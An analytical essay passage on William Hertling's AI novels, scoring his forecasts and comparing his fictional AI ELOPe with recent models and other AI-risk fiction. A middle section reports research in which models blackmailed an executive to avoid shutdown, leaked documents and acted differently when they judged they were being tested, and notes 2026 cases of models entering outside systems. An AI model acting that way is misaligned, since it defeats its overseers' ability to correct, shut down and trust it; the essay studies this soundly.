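The hard-drive forecast is the most instructive because the trend behind it held. Around 2006, Hertling plotted the capacities of hard drives and flash memory and saw that flash would overtake in 2016. That year, Samsung began shipping a 15-terabyte flash drive, which held more than any hard drive on sale. Manufacturers still make hard drives, though, because they cost less per byte, which matters to data centres that store a lot of data. His method correctly predicted when flash could replace hard drives in capacity, but customers also considered price.

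Hertling's forecast for data centres went wrong in a similar way. In 2014 he calculated that computers were shrinking by about 19% a year, and that by 2035 they would be smaller than a stick of chewing gum and 2,000 times as powerful as those of 2014. His living room could hold 100,000 of them, which he equated with two million computers of 2014, or roughly all of Google's computing power. The correct figure is 200 million, a hundred times his. He concluded that closet-sized data centres would replace the massive ones then under construction, which would be "totally obsolete in twenty years".

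So far the opposite is happening. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to double to 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Many of the buildings Hertling had in mind may well be out of date by 2034, but closets could replace them only if the trend reversed sharply in the four years after 2030.

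Hertling had worked out how much room the computing of 2014 would need in 2034, but he did not allow for people wanting far more computing once it became cheap. The oversight is odd because the trouble in his own novel, *Avogadro Corp*, starts with a shortage of servers.

In 2015, the lorry maker Freightliner showed a prototype that could drive itself on motorways in daylight and good weather. Hertling responded by citing a blog post that counted six million professional drivers, including those of taxis, buses and delivery vans, and wrote that virtually all of those jobs would "evaporate over the next ten to fifteen years". Ten years have now passed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million drivers of heavy lorries alone in 2024, and projected growth of about 4% by 2034. Hertling was roughly right about when the technology would work, since driverless taxis carry paying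 passengers in several American cities and Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a human at the wheel in 2025. For the rest of his forecast to come true, employers would have to replace nearly all drivers in less than four years.

Some of his other forecasts about work can't be scored because he gave no dates. NPR had put the chance of automation at 18% for airline pilots and 3% for database administrators, and he raised these to at least 50% and at least 80%. He reasoned that cutting the crew from two pilots to one would eliminate half the pilots' jobs, but that is the share of jobs lost if airlines make the cut, not the probability that they will.

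He was partly right about how AI would spread. He expected it to "really take off" around 2025, when a personal computer would match the $3 million of hardware behind IBM's Watson and hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts could join in. Enthusiasts can now run powerful AI at home. In November 2026, for example, Willison reported running an open model, Qwen 3.8, on his laptop. But AI took off before 2025, and the leading companies used far more hardware than any enthusiast could afford.

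### ELOPe beside the models of 2025 and 2026

In a later post, Hertling connects *Kill Process* with deepfakes and with the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a firm used the personal data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. He adds that ChatGPT and similar models have made people realise how much can be faked. ChatGPT is the most recent AI in his published comparisons, and the comparison below between ELOPe and newer AI is not his.

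The language optimisation that Hertling marked "Made Up" no longer looks far-fetched. Developers have built general models that can write about almost any topic, rather than the thousands of separate models Jacob Perkins envisaged. A user who wants a message tailored to a particular manager can describe the manager to the model.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments that closely resemble the plot of *Avogadro Corp*. The researchers gave 16 leading models from several developers the job of handling email at a simulated company. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the company's email that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers then recorded whether the model tried to blackmail him.

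Most of the models resorted to blackmail much of the time. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In those runs, the model faced replacement and the company was abandoning the goal it had given the model. When the researchers removed both conditions, the blackmail stopped, but either one alone was enough to make some models misbehave. Directly telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't end it. In another scenario, the models could leak confidential documents to a competitor that shared their goal, and every model did so at least some of the time.

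ELOPe is in much the same position when it is about to lose its servers. It deceives people without being told to, just as these models resorted to blackmail. The results make the planning that Hertling left off his list of technologies look more believable.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how often this would happen in practice. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave the models few other ways of protecting their goals, and they put the affair and the shutdown in the same small set of emails. They knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with under 7% where it stated that it was being evaluated. Models also learn from stories in which machines resist being switched off, so some of the resemblance to fiction could be imitation.

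Over the following weeks, ELOPe acquires servers, commissions software and arms a barge. None of the models did any of these things, but the scenarios gave them little opportunity to try.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta confirmed that models being tested had entered real outside systems. Like ELOPe, these models were carrying out a task when they went beyond what the people in charge had intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges that the company's models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It finds no attempt at concealment in the four cases it covers, whereas ELOPe depends on concealment.

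## How the novels were received and how they compare with other fiction about AI risk

Every publisher Hertling approached turned down *Avogadro Corp*. One editor said he liked singularity stories but not this one. According to *The Savvy Self-Publisher*, a Poets & Writers Magazine profile (Englander, 2015), Hertling published the book himself and sold about 150 copies in the first month, roughly half of them to strangers.

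### Who read the books

Hertling looked for readers who worked with technology. He aimed Facebook advertisements at fans of "similarly geeky" books by novelists such as Daniel Suarez and Charles Stross, and he sent copies to the chief executives of a hundred start-ups, hoping they would influence others. Sales jumped when Brad Feld, a well-known venture capitalist, blogged about the novel. By the next year Hertling was selling 2,000 books a month, and by late 2015 the four Singularity novels had together sold more than 60,000 copies.

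Those sales are high for a self-published series, but a reader who bought all four books is counted four times. If the typical buyer bought two, the series had about 30,000 buyers, or about one for every 9,000 adults in the United States.

A literary agent offered to represent Hertling and wanted to aim the books at a broader science fiction readership, though even this plan would mainly have reached people who already read science fiction. They discussed it for about nine months and gave up. By then, Hertling told Englander, he felt he was starting to understand his "core audience of computer programmers and geeks".

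The endorsements come from much the same circle. On his web page for *Avogadro Corp*, Hertling quotes six people by name: Feld, the founder of a business school, the founder of several websites, two novelists, and Gene Kim, with whom he had started Tripwire. Feld treated the thriller as a forecast, writing that the issues in it would affect people "by 2015, if not sooner". One of the novelists, Ramez Naam, suggests in his endorsement that Hertling's singularity "may be just around the corner", but in 2014 he argued that the singularity is further away than it appears. Praise on a book's sales page is a poor guide to what the endorser believes, and the same caution applies to the three words Hertling quotes from Wired, "Chilling and compelling".

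Independent reviewers liked the first novel too, with reservations. Howitt called it excellent and a must-read for anyone interested in the uses of AI, and he bought the sequel as soon as he finished it. But he did not recommend it for the Hall of Fame of the Cybersecurity Canon, a list of books security professionals ought to read. He doesn't explain why, but he says most security professionals have already seen every trick ELOPe uses, so they may have had little to learn from the book. John Walker, the programmer who reviews books at Fourmilab, thought it captured the feel of working at a high-tech company "just right".

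The book blogger Mal Warwick gave the story four out of five. He thought a reader who knew email and Google Search and was "minimally tech-savvy" would understand its frequent technical references. He called *The Last Firewall* a disappointment. Hertling found that people either loved the technology in the first two novels or thought it utterly implausible.

In a 2019 speaker biography, the University of Colorado stated that Hertling's books were required reading in the US Air Force's Future Combat Strategy course. The biography gives no titles, dates or student numbers, and speakers often supply their own. If the statement is right, the novels reached people whose decisions about AI could matter a good deal. However, an instructor can assign a novel to start a debate without thinking that its events are likely.

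### Other ways to write about AI risk

Feld compared *Avogadro Corp* with Suarez's *Daemon*. Some later writers have more definite lessons in mind than Hertling did.

Max Harms is an alignment researcher who studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. His novels include *Crystal Society* and *Red Heart*, a thriller about China and AGI. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, he says he worked current alignment theory into the plot, including some of his own research. He also says writing about AI no longer feels like a theoretical exercise, because he is now trying to predict the next few years. Harms says he hopes *Red Heart* will help keep humanity from "racing recklessly towards the precipice", whereas Hertling never presented his first novel as a warning.

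Kimmich (2026) uses a different method in *The Flowers of AI Algernon*. In the novel, an AI system called Vesper reports on its own work every evening and ends each report with a confidence score. The score rises for eleven weeks and is 0.95 on the day someone compromises the system. Two security specialists at different organisations each see half of the problem, but a contract forbids them to speak to each other. An appendix sets out ten security measures, each based on a real failure, for people who run AI systems at work.

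A much shorter example is an extract from *Soul Bound*, a novel serialised online, which a reader posted in reply to *AI Fables*, an essay on what fiction about AI should try to convey. A singer named Kafana meets three genies and asks the first two for a sausage. Tom, who is weak, serves it on a plate. Dick, who is more powerful, puts it through her head. Harry is stronger still and tries to be helpful, but he grants only one wish and nobody can stop him once he starts. When Kafana asks him to maximise human happiness, he shows her crowded cages of people on drips of drugs. Harmless Tom then grows as powerful as Harry because her friend tells him to.

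| Work | Source of danger | Technical material | Setting | Likely reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity series | Ordinary software acquires power and aims of its own | Programming and office life, with notes on Hertling's blog | 2015 to the mid-2040s | Programmers and science fiction fans |
| *Red Heart* | AGI | Alignment theory | A few years ahead | People who would not read a technical paper |
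| *The Flowers of AI Algernon* | A compromised AI that cannot detect its own decline | Ten measures in an appendix | Roughly the present | People who run AI systems |
| The genies in *Soul Bound* | A careless wish | None | No date | Readers of web fiction |

The last of Kafana's lessons is more or less the plot of *Avogadro Corp*. The fable makes the point in a page, but it can't show how a program would gain that power. Hertling can show this because he knows how managers approve things by email, and that part of his novel would be hard to shorten.

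Kimmich's appendix lists ten measures that readers can use even if they don't believe anything about Vesper. Hertling left this kind of practical advice to his blog.

The endings also differ. ELOPe survives into the sequels, and readers have to decide whether peace on those terms is acceptable. Kimmich's last act has chapters called "Rollback" and "Last Report", which suggest that people regain control. Kafana concludes that anyone who meets an all-powerful genie shouldn't make a wish.

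Harms complains that in most recent fiction an AI "acts basically like a weird human". Hertling's first novel does well by this standard, because nobody can tell whether its AI, ELOPe, has anything like a mind. His later novels do less well, since their AIs guard their reputations and fight wars.

### The case for fiction

Harms defends using fiction to communicate AI risk in an essay published the day *Red Heart* came out. He argues that people tend to believe a detailed account more readily than a vague one, probably because someone who knows the details usually has firsthand experience. A good novel benefits from this tendency even when readers know it is fiction.

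He also thinks that readers of fiction are less defensive. Harms rejects Chinese communism, but he could write communist characters and explore how they see the world without feeling that he had to refute them. An essay making the same case might only have started an argument. Novels also hold people's attention for longer. Harms has met many laypeople who read all of *AI 2027*, an online scenario published in 2025, but would never have got through a technical paper half as long. A novelist can also pick an answer to a question on which experts may disagree, such as whether some current models really seek power or are only playing a role, and explore what follows.

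He relies mainly on anecdotes for evidence. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenage hacker almost starts a world war, and ordered a national security review that led to the first federal directives against hacking. Several people in AI safety have told Harms that *Crystal Society* made them aware of the risks. One reader commented under the essay that the trilogy had helped them grasp the difference between more intelligence and a different kind of intelligence, which led them to Nick Bostrom's work.

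The novel that people in AI safety mention most is probably *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Harms lists three researchers who have cited it as central to their involvement. Another commenter recalled that at a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, a few people looked for a question that would split the attendees in half, and the first that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?"

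Like the news stories that readers sent Hertling, these reports leave out people who read the book and were unmoved. Harms acknowledges this weakness. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical writing, and when other people tell him how they got involved, he sees no clear lean towards fiction or away from it. He also concedes that one temperament might explain both his love of *Dune* and his interest in superintelligence. The comment about Bostrom is stronger evidence than the rest, because the reader could name an idea they had learned from the novel and what they read next.

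### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky also wrote the best-known objection to learning about AI from stories, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He recalls that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first response he heard mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a story. An author picks events because they are exciting, so even a large number of novels is a badly biased sample of possible futures.

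Harms himself once told someone he wanted to impress that Disney does not own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel a few years earlier and remembered it as a surprising fact.

Mistakes about policy are harder to catch. In *Looking at the Edge of the Singularity*, a review of the whole series published by the Potomac Institute, a science policy organization, the reviewer grants that the future may not turn out as Hertling portrays it. But he also writes that any regulation limiting the part AIs play in society "could have disastrous outcomes", and his only support is the novels. Restrictions lead to disaster in *The Turing Exception* because Hertling wrote it that way, and a different novelist could have written a book in which early restrictions saved everyone.

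Harms's first argument for fiction is uncomfortably close to Yudkowsky's objection. Psychologists call the habit he describes the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a detailed statement more probable than a general one that already includes it. Yet every step added to a plot makes the whole plot less likely. If each of five steps has a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. A sixth such step makes the story richer but lowers the chance to about 12%.

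A novel's plot can be improbable even if the kind of disaster it depicts is likely. If an AI could escape control in four unrelated ways, each with a 17% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 53%. Someone who shows that the events of *Avogadro Corp* are unlikely has therefore shown very little about whether AI is dangerous. A reader also learns nothing about the odds from finding those events gripping.

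Stories about AI risk don't have to be treated as forecasts. *AI Fables* proposes that fiction should convey the "nuts and bolts" of AI risk and let readers reach their own conclusions. For example, a story could convey the argument that almost any goal leads an AI to seek resources, but it shouldn't promote the message that alignment research is great. The essay expresses uncertainty about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but much more confidence that the ideas behind the worry are worth understanding.

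This seems right, and it applies to ELOPe. The claim that a program told to make a project succeed will treat its own shutdown as a failure doesn't depend on plot details such as armed barges, so a reader can examine it apart from the novel.

But a story can also teach a mechanism that is wrong or out of date. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky warned against tales of genies who do exactly what people ask, although he had written such tales himself. He argued that they made sense when it seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. He thinks nobody can use deep learning, in which a program learns from examples, to give a superintelligence a particular goal that will last as it grows smarter, so people will never get the chance to word a wish badly. Another commenter replied that the stories still teach people to be careful what they ask for, and that deep learning might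 yet produce AI that takes orders.

*Avogadro Corp* is a genie story in this sense, since David types in a goal and ELOPe pursues it. It is a more accurate picture of the AI of 2026 than Yudkowsky's comment implies, because people do give models goals in plain language, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiments. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, though, a reader of the novel will worry about the wording of instructions when the deeper problem is that training may not instil the intended goal at all.

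Harms suggests that authors point out what they are unsure of and let readers think about it before giving an answer in the plot. Hertling does this with ELOPe's motives.

### Experiments on stories and opinion

Controlled studies of fiction and attitudes to AI are scarce. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran one of the closest to this, and describe it on the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the questions about films first, to bring fictional robots to mind. This made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of the films.

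The article gives no effect size. The finding about fans is also hard to interpret, because people choose what they watch, and whatever draws someone to science fiction might also make them wary of armed robots. The experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen, which is a much weaker influence than reading a 300-page novel.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), a study on another subject, compared stories full of personal experience with stories full of opinion. Readers of the personal stories reported more respect for and trust in people who disagreed with them, but did not change their own positions. Harms may well be right that stories lower people's defences, but that doesn't mean the stories persuade them.

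*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two randomised experiments in which people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under possible future policies. Their attitudes changed substantially on satellite security but only weakly on science funding. People who knew less about the issue beforehand changed their attitudes more. A printed novel might change attitudes less because it can't put each reader's own life into the plot.

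There is more evidence about non-fiction. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. For the first change, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. That is overwhelming evidence of a shift, but it doesn't measure the shift's size. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is what most of these novels are about. Everyone answered straight after reading, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

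*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% before a Harvard book talk to 70% after it. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk on the subject, and their estimates were already high beforehand. Estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject.

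If newcomers change their minds most easily, Hertling was selling to the wrong people, because programmers who enjoy Charles Stross have usually heard of the singularity. The killer-robots survey suggests that fans are easier to influence, since only the keenest ones responded to the reminder. But it measured familiarity with a genre, and people can know a lot of films about robots without knowing the arguments about AI.

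None of these experiments could detect the kind of influence Harms describes, in which a book completely changes the lives of very few readers. If 60,000 people read a novel and one in 5,000 went on to work on AI safety because of it, the field would gain twelve researchers. That would be a real gain for a small field, but a survey of 1,000 readers would probably include none of them.
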